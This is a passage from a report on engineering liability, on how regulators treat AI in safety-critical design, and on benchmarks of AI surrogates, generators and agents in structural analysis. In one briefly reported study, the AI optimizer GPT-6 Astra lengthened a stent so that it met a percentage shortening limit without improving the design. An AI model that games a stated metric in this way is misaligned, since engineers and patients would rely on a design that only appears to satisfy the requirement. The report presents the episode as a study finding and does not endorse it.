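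Government agencies have stronger protection from liability. In 1973 a fire on a Varig Boeing 707 killed 123 people near Paris. Families and the airline sued the US government, arguing that its inspectors had certified the airplane negligently. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the FAA could not be sued for deciding to check only a sample of the manufacturer's work, because the law protects such policy choices. The manufacturer was responsible for complying with the safety rules. FAA approval therefore does not transfer the cost of an error to the government. Hong Kong's building department gets the same result by disclaiming responsibility for the programs on its list.

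### Software licenses

The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare its bid for work on a Seattle hospital in 1993. The program had a bug, and the bid came out about $1.95 million too low. Mortenson won the contract and sued Timberline for the difference. Timberline had known about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers who had run into it, but not to Mortenson.

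In M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline (2000), the Washington Supreme Court enforced a software license that limited any claim to the fee Mortenson had paid. Mortenson argued that it had never agreed to the limit because the terms came with the disks, after it had placed its order. The court held that the terms were part of the contract and that the limit was not unconscionable. Mortenson bore the loss, although the program was defective and the seller knew it.

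The ruling is less harsh than it looks, because both sides were businesses, such liability limits were common in the trade, and a seller that had to insure every customer's bids would charge much more. But under it, an engineer whose stress program has a hidden error may be fully liable to the client and able to recover only the price of the program from the seller.

A software license does not bind a person injured by a falling roof, because that person never agreed to it. They could sue the software company for negligence or try a product liability claim, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous one. It held that the ideas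 in a book are not a product. But it said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated the same way.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 law on defective products and expressly includes software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, and older software remains under the old rules.

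The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a clause like Timberline's would not protect it.

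Suppose a balcony collapses in Lyon because a stress program added two loads with the wrong sign, and a tenant breaks a leg. The tenant could claim from the software company without showing that it was careless. If the engineer was also at fault for not checking the result, the company would still owe the tenant full compensation, but might recover part of it from the engineer.

Engineers and builders would gain little from the directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and some lost data. Mortenson's loss was purely commercial, so it would not qualify. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which matters because engineers use some open-source finite-element programs. An engineer's own design is a service, so national negligence rules still govern it.

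Liability under the directive also requires a defect in the program. At Hartford the designers left out the braces, and at Sleipner they used too coarse a mesh, so neither program gave a wrong answer to the problem it was given. A claimant might argue that a program is defective if it doesn't warn about a poor mesh, since a product's instructions count in judging its safety. But a claim against the engineer would probably be easier.

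### What a signer can check

The case for a personal signature is that it gives someone both a reason to find errors and the authority to stop the work. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, discovered that winds striking the building at its corners put more stress on the frame than the design had allowed for. The builders had also bolted joints that were meant to be welded in the original design. Maschke notes that computers did not cause these problems and could not have prevented them. LeMessurier told the owner and the city, and welders strengthened the joints. According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 account in the *New Yorker*, LeMessurier's insurers paid $2 million and Citicorp paid the rest of the cost.

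LeMessurier could do this because he understood the error once he looked for it. An engineer who signs a finite-element analysis can check some things well and others hardly at all:

| What the signer can do | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the input with the drawings | Wrong load, size or material | An assumption missing from both |
| Add up the forces at the supports | A load left out | Supports modeled as too stiff |
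| Look at the deformed shape | A part moving the wrong way | A local stress that is far too low |
| Repeat the analysis on a finer mesh | Too few elements | A part left out of the model |
| Read the program's manual and test problems | A method unsuited to the structure | A fault that the manual does not mention |

None of these requires the signer to repeat the calculation, which Maschke accepts would be too complex and slow to do by hand for a finite-element model. He recommends checking whether the graphical output makes sense, reviewing documented procedures and comparing results with similar work. He also points out that hand calculation was slow enough to give an engineer hours to think about whether the method suited the problem. An engineer who gets the answer in minutes has to set that time aside deliberately, and a client may not want to pay for it.

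Sometimes the signer never sees the analysis. Jones described a study of coke drums, tall refinery vessels that bulge after repeated heating and cooling. Analysts simulated many sizes and shapes of bulge and reduced the results to a single graph, which an inspector could use during a shutdown to decide whether a drum was fit to go back into service. This is a sensible way to use demanding calculations, and the inspector can measure a bulge accurately. But the inspector cannot tell from the graph whether the simulations were right, so the graph needs to show the range of drums and bulges for which it is valid.

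Liability also gives the signer too weak a reason to pay for checks when the possible loss is far more than the signer's assets and insurance would cover. Suppose an independent review costs $20,000 and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 million disaster. The review is worth buying, because its expected benefit to everyone is $100,000. But an engineering firm with $2 million of insurance and few other assets can't pay more than about $2 million, so its own expected saving is only about $2,000. The firm may still order the review out of concern for the public, its reputation or its license. Building codes have reason to require independent review of large or unusual structures, because a requirement doesn't depend on those motives or on the designer's liability.

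When an analysis is beyond the signer's competence, the honest options are to have a specialist seal that part, have someone else build a separate model, test the structure, or choose a design that is easier to analyze. Maschke concludes that engineers may use a program for a problem they could not work out by hand, as long as they understand its limits. But engineers can misjudge how well they understand those limits. According to Hoke, inspectors at Hartford found that the roof frame sagged more than expected while it was still on the ground, and later measured the doubled sag on the pylons. The designers heard about both. They could have seen that something was wrong without access to the program's code, but their confidence in the analysis led them to explain the evidence away.

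## What regulators and professional bodies have ruled on AI in engineering, 2023 to 2026

An engineer who seals a drawing is responsible for the calculation behind it, whatever tool produced it. Between 2023 and 2026 regulators and standards bodies considered whether AI needed further rules. Most of their documents on AI are drafts or advice, and the binding US rules on aircraft strength and reactor accidents do not mention AI.

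### Surrogate, agent and generator

AI can do three jobs in a design. Suppose an engineer needs the peak stress in the tapered steel bar. A surrogate model, trained on many earlier analyses or tests, would predict the stress without solving the equations. An agent would set up the problem in an established finite-element program, choose the supports and mesh, run it and report the result. A generator would propose the shape of the bar.

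A surrogate may be wrong about a bar unlike those in its training data. An agent can leave out a brace or use too coarse a mesh, as the designers at Hartford and Sleipner did, even when the program works correctly. A generator can propose a dangerous shape, but a sound analysis will show that it is unsafe.

Reactor designers are working on surrogate models for critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which a blanket of steam forms on a fuel rod. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the cladding temperature jumps. Designers traditionally predict critical heat flux with formulas fitted to laboratory measurements. Engineers from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse were due to present machine-learning models of critical heat flux for reactor design on October 7, 2025, according to an American Nuclear Society program (2025). Westinghouse has described such methods as still under development.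 An international benchmark exercise is also comparing machine-learning methods on this problem, and *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents results from its first phase.

This is a fairly easy case for regulators, because the traditional formula is also a curve fitted to data, and they already have to check whether the measurements cover the conditions in the reactor. But a neural network has far more adjustable numbers than the formula, so it can fit the measurements closely and still behave strangely between them.

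Design generators are useful for refueling. Every year or two, operators replace part of a reactor's fuel and rearrange the rest. The arrangement affects how much energy the fuel yields and how hot the hottest rod gets, and there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. The agenda on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page includes a March 2025 talk on ACE, Westinghouse's machine-learning tool for optimizing these arrangements. Engineers at Blue Wave AI Labs described a similar search for boiling-water reactors at an American Nuclear Society meeting. They combined neural-network surrogates with a core simulator called PARCS and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best designs in a batch, mixes and alters them, and repeats.

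In the United States, a pattern found this way would not need special approval. Since 1988 the NRC has let plants set many operating limits for each fuel cycle without amending their licenses, as long as they use calculation methods the agency has approved. The pattern is checked with those methods whether a person or an algorithm proposed it. Because the approval concerns the analysis and not the pattern's origin, it is hard to find out how many certified designs began as an algorithm's suggestion. The two talks are evidence that companies are developing such tools, but not that a regulator has accepted a core designed with them.

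Less is documented about AI working as an agent in safety-critical work. In 2023 Bo Ni and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published MechAgents, a group of language-model agents that write, run and correct finite-element code. They tested it on elasticity problems where no one's safety depended on the answers.

A demonstration in nuclear licensing came closer to regulated work, although the AI wrote a document and did not run a solver. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a tool from the company Everstar used preliminary safety documents to draft a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day. The US Department of Energy said a team would normally take four to six weeks. A specialist who reviewed the chapter found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document," a first issue that engineers expect to revise. The time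 saved depends on how long the checking takes. At 15 minutes a page, one reviewer would need 52 hours, still much less than the team's four to six weeks.

In June 2025, Hall and Bales of the NRC told state officials that many of the industry's uses of AI were in activities the agency does not regulate, and that uses in regulated areas were "coming soon" (*NRC and Artificial Intelligence*).

### When a tool needs its own approval

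In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed a test for when AI tools need qualification, which is formal acceptance for a particular purpose. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Aircraft software standards have long treated ordinary software tools similarly.

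Suppose a surrogate model predicts the stress in a wing rib under 5,000 loads, and an engineer recalculates the 20 worst cases with an established finite-element program. The engineer has verified those 20 results but has relied on the surrogate to rule out the other 4,980. If the surrogate underestimated the true worst case and left it out of the 20, nobody would recalculate it. On a strict reading of the test, the surrogate would therefore need qualification, even though the established program produced every number in the final report.

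The check must also be independent. A second copy of the same model would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and an agent that reviews its own mesh may keep the assumption that made the mesh wrong.

EASA wrote the paper for discussion, so it does not bind manufacturers. Other standards bodies are working on the same question. ISO 22440, a draft international standard on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from a workshop held by ELISA (2026), an industry project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

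### Aircraft: a proposal, a draft standard and a roadmap

EASA's main proposal, NPA 2025-07, concerns AI in aviation systems more than AI in the design office. EASA published it in November 2025, with detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had not responded by September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

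The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA also wants to prepare for systems that act with little or no human intervention, which it calls Level 3. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which covers these systems and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. It took comments on the draft until August 12 (EASA, 2026). EASA has also warned that a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs training, a clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system.

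The joint standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a committee in 2019 to write it. An August 2025 presentation on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due December 31, 2026, with supporting reports due in June 2027.

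The standard will cover machine learning built into aircraft systems and equipment. A stress model that a manufacturer uses only for design is a different problem, because it isn't installed on the aircraft and engineers can check its results before anyone builds the part.

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterward, which is harder to assure because the version in use may differ from the version tested. The FAA also advised against describing AI as if it were a person, since the people who design and use it remain responsible. The roadmap is a plan and creates no requirements.

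A neural network that predicted wing stresses would still have to satisfy section 25.307, which is binding. The network would start with no record of reliability, so its manufacturer would have to build one through tests.

### The EU AI Act and safety components

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It came into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess under certain EU laws, including those on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and provide for human oversight.

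A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI controller that opens a relief valve on a pressure vessel would fit this definition. A surrogate model that an engineer used to choose the vessel's wall thickness probably would not, because it never becomes part of the vessel. An error in either could cause an explosion, but errors in the surrogate would have to be handled under pressure equipment law and through the engineer's own liability.

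Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal partly for this purpose.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, and the rules for safety components of listed products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers therefore have to check the amended text for the current dates.

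### Reactors: existing rules and missing guidance

The NRC looks at how companies use AI in activities it already regulates and does not regulate AI as a separate technology, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*. The rules for accident programs would apply to a surrogate inside such a program, so the company would have to compare the results with experiments and estimate the uncertainty.

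In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. NRC staff summarize the finding as a framework that is "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. (Since an executive order of September 2026, NRC pages have been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," but the new term refers to the same technologies.)

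Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, gave more detail. The assessment found possible gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. One was "special computations." The contractor that did the study, Southwest Research Institute, recommended new guidance on four subjects:

- the quality of data
- systematic testing that covers rare events
- fail-safe design
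- testing and documentation of computations and predictions.

An NRC working group then compared nine ways to issue guidance. It preferred reports, staff guidance or a single regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on standards from professional societies, and making no changes. The assessment had found that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps.

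The working group also observed that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. The rules allow a company to use AI but do not specify how much evidence is enough, which seriously qualifies "generally sufficient." The aircraft rule on reliable analysis has the same weakness. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted Dennis making a similar point, that things get "more nuanced" when the agency has to verify that AI is explainable.

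International work has so far produced principles. In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. According to MeriTalk, the three regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow pace of change. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a later exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. Such boundaries would be a way to enforce the domain of validity, which nobody enforced when engineers used the Crater formula for Columbia.

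NRC staff also use AI. One staff member gave a talk in September 2025 on using it to review applications for power increases. If applicants and reviewers come to rely on similar models, the agency will have to work harder to keep its review independent.

### The FDA's draft on AI evidence

The most detailed US procedure for judging AI evidence comes from medicine. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for drugs, drawing on V&V 40, ASME's standard for simulations of medical devices. The steps are similar to the nine that the FDA recommends for those simulations.

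The company again rates model risk from the AI's influence and the consequence of an error. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence of the AI | High | Low |
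| Consequence of an error | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The rating for Drug B seems too generous for some faults. Measuring a sample would probably catch a machine underfilling the whole batch. But if one vial in 1,000 is short, a sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including a short vial, so the AI would in practice be the only check.

Under EASA's test, a fully verified tool may need no qualification, but the FDA would still rate a low-influence model as a medium risk if an error could kill someone, and would expect some evidence about the model.

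The FDA borrowed only the early steps of V&V 40, because ASME wrote that standard for models based on physics. A neural network has no mesh to refine, so the FDA instead asks companies to describe the data they used to train and tune the model, and to show that the data is accurate, complete and representative of the patients or factory concerned. It also asks them to plan for data drift, in which the inputs gradually become unlike the training data and the model performs worse without any change to its code.

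The FDA's draft focuses on AI that produces evidence about a drug. It does not cover AI that discovers drugs, or AI that helps write an application without affecting patient safety or the reliability of study results. This makes sense for drugs, because every candidate has to go through laboratory and clinical tests, whether a person or an AI proposed it. A building has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so engineers have to rely more on calculation to show that it is safe.

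The FDA had experience to draw on, having received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016, according to an FDA bulletin. But the FDA lists the guidance as a draft, "Not for implementation," and even a final version would only be advice. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

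### ASME and building departments

ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee covers the verification and validation of AI and machine-learning models. ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists it as due to meet in May 2026 alongside the committee responsible for V&V 40. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer, is an NRC engineer who has performed more than 30 reviews of reactor safety models. His *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* discusses how to judge machine-learning models. Having a reviewer as chair should help the subcommittee ask for evidence that a regulator can use.

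Until a committee writes something more specific, designers remain responsible for the assumptions in their programs, as the foreword to ASME's Code states. An engineer can look up a finite-element program's assumptions in its manual, but a neural network's assumptions are spread over thousands or millions of numbers. The engineer can examine the training data and test the answers but cannot read the assumptions directly.

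A copyright notice in ASME conference proceedings (ASME, 2025) also prohibits using the contents to train or improve AI. This is a condition on copying, not a safety rule, but similar terms on codes and standards would affect companies that want to build design assistants from them.

Cities have started to use AI to check plans. In April 2025 California's governor announced that the city and county of Los Angeles would offer Archistar's software to people rebuilding after that January's fires. The software checks drawings against zoning and building rules before the owner applies for a permit. Such a program can detect that a house is too close to the street, but it is much harder to notice that an engineer has modeled a hinged support as rigid.

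The following table sorts the main documents by their legal force, and by whether they would cover an AI model that calculates the strength of a part:

| Document | Status | Covers a strength calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 25.307 of the US aircraft rules | Binding | Yes, without mentioning AI |
| NRC rules for accident programs | Binding | No, but they would cover an AI model of cooling |
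| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Probably not, if the model is not part of the product |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Draft | Mainly for AI in aviation systems |
| SAE and EUROCAE's standard | Draft | No, it is for machine learning in aircraft equipment |
| FDA guidance on drugs | Draft, and advisory when final | No |
| EASA's test for AI tools | Opinion | Yes |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No specific requirements |
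| NRC assessment | Advice to the agency | Partly, as "special computations" |

### Sealing work done with AI

Engineering societies have offered only opinions on how the duty of responsible charge applies to AI-assisted work. In July 2024 the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy stating that AI cannot bear responsibility or replace the judgment of a licensed engineer.

The National Society of Professional Engineers went into more detail the same year. Its ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had used AI to draft a report and a set of plans for changes to groundwater equipment. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only glanced at the plans, and the client found that they had wrong dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

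The ethics board saw nothing wrong with using the tools, but held that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, as with other design software. That comparison is reasonable for a drafting tool but less convincing for a surrogate that supplies the only evidence of strength, because a reviewer who does not know about it cannot ask what data it was trained on.

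The client in this case could see the mistakes on the drawings. A stress that a model had underestimated by half would look like any other number, so the engineer could not find the error by careful reading alone and would need a separate calculation or a test.

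## Whether the finite-element precedent fits designs produced by AI

The case for certifying AI-assisted designs under the existing rules is an argument from precedent:

1. Safety bodies accepted computed results from methods that had agreed with tests within a known domain of validity.
2. Engineers can collect the same kind of evidence for AI output.
3. The same people can answer for the result.
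4. The route that worked for finite-element analysis will therefore work for AI.

Different groups defend different parts of the precedent. NRC staff consider their rules "generally sufficient" for AI, apart from some gaps. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board compared AI with other design software, and both the board and the American Society of Civil Engineers hold that a licensed engineer remains responsible. Most of the doubts about the precedent come from researchers who have tested AI systems on engineering work.

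The claim about what safety bodies did describes the aircraft rule well, but it is only partly true. New York accepted its first programs because they matched a few hand calculations, and the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years before anyone could check the accident programs against a real core. A regulator that wants tests before it accepts an AI method would be stricter than many of its predecessors. It would have good reason to be stricter, because the accident programs of 1970 did not predict that steam would block the emergency water.

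### Judging a design whatever produced it

A structural analysis starts from a shape, a material and loads, so the arithmetic is the same whoever drew the shape. The NRC already relies on this when it lets plants check refueling patterns with approved methods. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) applies the idea to buildings. A language model proposes the structure, and the framework tests it with a finite-element solver and a code-checking program, neither of which the model can influence.

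In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra changed about 1,650 values that define the shape of a magnesium stent. It was allowed 15 simulations of about two hours each. People wrote the simulation, the limits and the scoring program. The best design lowered the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, compared with 10% for Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, from the same starting design.

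The researchers also tested an earlier AI design in a more detailed simulation of the whole deployment. The model had never been given data from this simulation. The design had 25% less strain than the original in the simulation used to optimize it, and 14% less in the detailed one. Both simulations stop once the stent is in place, so neither covers the years of heartbeats that follow.

The main objection to judging a design this way is that code rules guard against the ways customary designs fail, while an optimizer can produce any shape that meets the stated limits, including one that fails in some other way. Starostina and colleagues ran into this twice. In trial calls, GPT-6 Astra made the stent longer, which reduced its percentage shortening without improving the design, so they wrote the limit as an absolute length. The second case involved Tosca, which is conventional software, so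 the problem is not limited to AI. Tosca cut the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which was its target, by 39%, while strain built up in neighboring patches outside that target.

Buckling is a simple example. Take a round aluminum strut 300 mm long that has to carry 20 kilonewtons of compression. If the only limit is a stress of 250 MPa, an optimizer that saves weight will shrink the strut to 80 square millimetres. A round bar with hinged ends and cross-section $A$ buckles at

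$$P = \frac{\pi E A^2}{4L^2}$$

With a stiffness of 70 gigapascals, this comes to 3.9 kilonewtons, about a fifth of the load. The strut needs a cross-section of 181 square millimetres to carry the full load. An engineer would easily see the problem in a single thin rod, but it is much harder to spot in a branching part with 60 struts of different shapes.

How far the objection goes depends on how the rule is written. The aircraft rule sets an outcome. The structure must carry ultimate load for three seconds, so a strut that buckles fails whatever its shape. Design by formula prescribes a method that works for familiar shapes. For example, Division 1 requires the designer to replace the metal removed by a nozzle hole with at least the same cross-section close by. For a 300 mm hole in a 67 mm wall, that is about 20,000 square millimetres. An optimizer could supply that area in a lump with a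 sharp step at its edge, which would meet the area requirement but start a fatigue crack.

Defenders of the precedent can reply that unfamiliar shapes should count as new structure, which manufacturers must test. The two designs below show how far the current rules already require this.

### An aircraft bracket

Suppose a generator designs an aluminum bracket for a limit load of 20 kilonewtons, so its ultimate load is 30. The FAA's circular would take the manufacturer through these steps:

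1. Analyze the bracket under every critical load, including buckling and permanent deformation.
2. Compare it with brackets that have already passed tests. If those were plates with ribs and this one is a web of struts, the old tests do not show how the joints between struts behave. The bracket then belongs in the "new" class.
3. Load a real bracket to 20 kilonewtons in several directions, and compare the measured strains with the model's.
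4. Apply 30 kilonewtons and hold it for three seconds.

The manufacturer never has to say that an algorithm designed the bracket. The tests would probably expose a strut that buckles early, and they are affordable because a bracket fits in an ordinary test machine. Separate rules cover fatigue.

The cost rises if the generator designs 40 brackets, each with its own layout. After testing several, the manufacturer could argue that the rest are similar and need only limited tests. But those tests provide evidence about one kind of bracket, not about the generator, which may produce a different kind after an update. Engineers would still have to compare each new bracket with the tested ones.

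### A vessel nozzle

Suppose an AI shapes the thickened metal around a nozzle on the 10 MPa vessel from the earlier examples. If Division 1 has no rule for the shape, the manufacturer has to convince the Authorized Inspector that it is as safe as a design that follows the rules. The inspector may reasonably reject it or ask for an analysis.

Division 2 fits better because it allows any shape that passes the analysis. In its thinner-walled class, the analyst raises the pressure in the model to 24 MPa and checks that the forces still balance, then checks for buckling, fatigue and cracking at overstretched spots. A licensed engineer certifies the report. The manufacturer examines the welds and tests the finished vessel once at 14.3 MPa.

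That pressure test is normally the only physical test of the shape, and it cannot reveal a fatigue problem. Pressure vessels therefore depend more on margins than aircraft do, and an optimizer tends to use up margins. For example, the best AI stent ended 0.003 mm inside its limit on internal width and within 0.3% of its limit on metal.

Trimming metal everywhere can also make a part more likely to crack early. If any spot designed right up to the fatigue limit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of cracking early, an ordinary nozzle with two such spots has a 0.2% chance of an early crack. A nozzle that an optimizer has trimmed until 40 spots are at the limit has a chance of about 4%, if the spots are independent. Each spot passes the same check in both designs. The code's check does not depend on how many spots are at the limit, probably because human designers rarely brought more than a few there.

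Testing would answer this objection too. The manufacturer could pressurize a model nozzle repeatedly, as the Pressure Vessel Research Committee did to check ASME's fatigue curves. But the pressure-vessel rules do not require this test for an unusual shape, whereas the aircraft rules come close to requiring one. The reply that unfamiliar shapes are new structure is therefore sound for the bracket, but it holds for the nozzle only if someone adds the test.

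### Surrogates outside their training range

A surrogate replaces the solver, and the case for accepting it is weaker. On a new shape, a finite-element program still balances the forces, and the analyst can refine the mesh to see how much the answer changes. A surrogate has no such check, and the evidence for it is a record of accuracy on cases like those in its training data.

Within that range, predictions can be accurate. Kunz and Choudhary (2026), in *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, trained a model on 11 plates under 20 loads, then tested it on new plates and new loads. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average. In the most favorable case, the model scored above 0.97, while older machine-learning methods scored 0.01 to 0.86. A regulator would also need to see the least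 favorable case.

A surrogate model's accuracy can collapse outside the range of its training data. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes a surrogate for car shapes that was tested on a family of sedans missing from its training data. Its average error was 14.9%, but its R² was −18.4, which means its typical error was more than four times the usual difference between one sedan and another. It therefore could not tell a good sedan from a bad one. The system did detect that the sedans were unlike its training data before anyone relied on the predictions.

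A conventional accuracy test may not reveal that a surrogate model is unreliable on designs unlike its training data. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) used shapes generated by a single algorithm for both training and the standard test, then tried the surrogate on 100 regular patterns such as circles and checkerboards. The surrogate did well on most but poorly on a few, especially very fine lattices. According to *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025), scientific machine learning often overlooks tests outside the training range. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) says that surrogates often underestimate their uncertainty outside that range, and that detailed credibility guidelines for particular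 fields are still missing.

Fitted formulas are a closer precedent for a surrogate, and they have a mixed history. Engineers used Zick's method for tanks safely for decades. But NASA's contractor applied the Crater formula far outside the range of its test data, and Appendix K allowed an unsafe formula for heat transfer.

Using a surrogate to search for designs also makes its errors worse, because the search favors parts whose stress the surrogate underestimates. Suppose 10,000 candidate parts all have a true peak stress of 100 MPa, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest prediction will be about 81 MPa, so the surrogate will be wrong by 19% on the part the search selects, even though it is usually within 5%. The manufacturer should therefore recalculate the chosen design with an established solver, and leave enough margin for the stress to be higher than the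 surrogate predicted.

Retraining raises the question of when a method has changed. The car surrogate was retrained on 120 new simulations of sedans, which can also change its predictions for the older families. The FAA asks manufacturers to validate a seat model again when they change the version of its software, and the same logic applies to retraining. A workable rule would be to keep a fixed set of test cases out of training, rerun them after every update, and treat a large change in the results as a new method. The NRC already uses a threshold of this kind for errors in programs that simulate accidents.

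### Agents that run the solver

An AI agent uses an established program, so the program's record still applies. The agent's modeling needs evidence, because modeling was the source of most of the errors in the Japanese surveys and of two of the best-known failures.

Agents have improved quickly. In July 2025, *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* reported that the language model Llama 3.3, tested on eight simple beam problems, was too unreliable for engineering use. By March 2026, the system in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* was over 90% accurate on 20 problems involving whole frames.

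Three harder tests followed. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested general coding agents on setting up simulations from written descriptions. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in 26 professional engineering programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on writing finite-element code for 17 demanding problems, such as modeling metal that hardens as it yields.

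| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and Zhang | 110 fluid-flow simulations | 96.4% correct |
| Shi and Zhang | 15 problems combining several kinds of physics | 33.3% correct |
| Gao and colleagues | 306 tasks in engineering programs | 44.7 points out of 100 |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Write code in one attempt | 87.1% correct |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Write, run and revise code, best of three attempts | 96.5% had at least one correct |
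| Hamdi and colleagues | The same model and set-up, all three attempts | 77.1% had all three correct |

The difference between the last two rows matters because one success in three attempts is useful only if the engineer can recognize the correct answer. Otherwise, the engineer needs the system to be right every time, and about a quarter of the time at least one of the three attempts was wrong.

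People also make modeling errors. In the Japanese surveys, about 13% to 24% of the buildings had errors in their calculations. *The FENET Plate/Shell Fabrication Procedural Benchmarks and 'Round-Robin' Exercise* sent the same problems to several analysts. In one problem, the structure deformed so much that the analysis had to account for its changing shape, but only two of ten respondents noticed this. Some respondents worked under time pressure, as engineers often do. According to NAFEMS notes on the problems, participants also seemed to disagree about when a plate becomes thick enough to need a different kind of element.

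The 13% error rate for the best single attempt is similar to the Japanese figures, but the agents had less to decide. The Japanese engineers had to judge matters such as whether a support was rigid, and do so for a whole building, whereas Hamdi and colleagues gave the models the equations, loads and boundary conditions. A job made of five of these coding tasks, with an independent 87% chance of success on each, would be entirely right only about half the time. In tests with professional software, 6 of 168 runs succeeded when a task required passing files between several programs. In one failure, the agent applied a load as a pressure where the task called for a force.

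However, models newer than those Gao and colleagues tested already exist, and agents are catching up on the work that human analysts do badly. It would be unreasonable to demand perfection from an agent when two out of ten is an acceptable score for people. A fair comparison would give agents and practicing engineers the same building drawings, but neither the benchmarks nor the surveys do this.

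Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Shi and Zhang point out that most benchmarks for simulation agents check only that the code runs, not that the physics is right. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a better standard with 150 structural-engineering scenarios. The agent's model and results must both match a reference, and when a request is unclear, the agent must ask about it or hold off on running the analysis.

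### Errors that look like results

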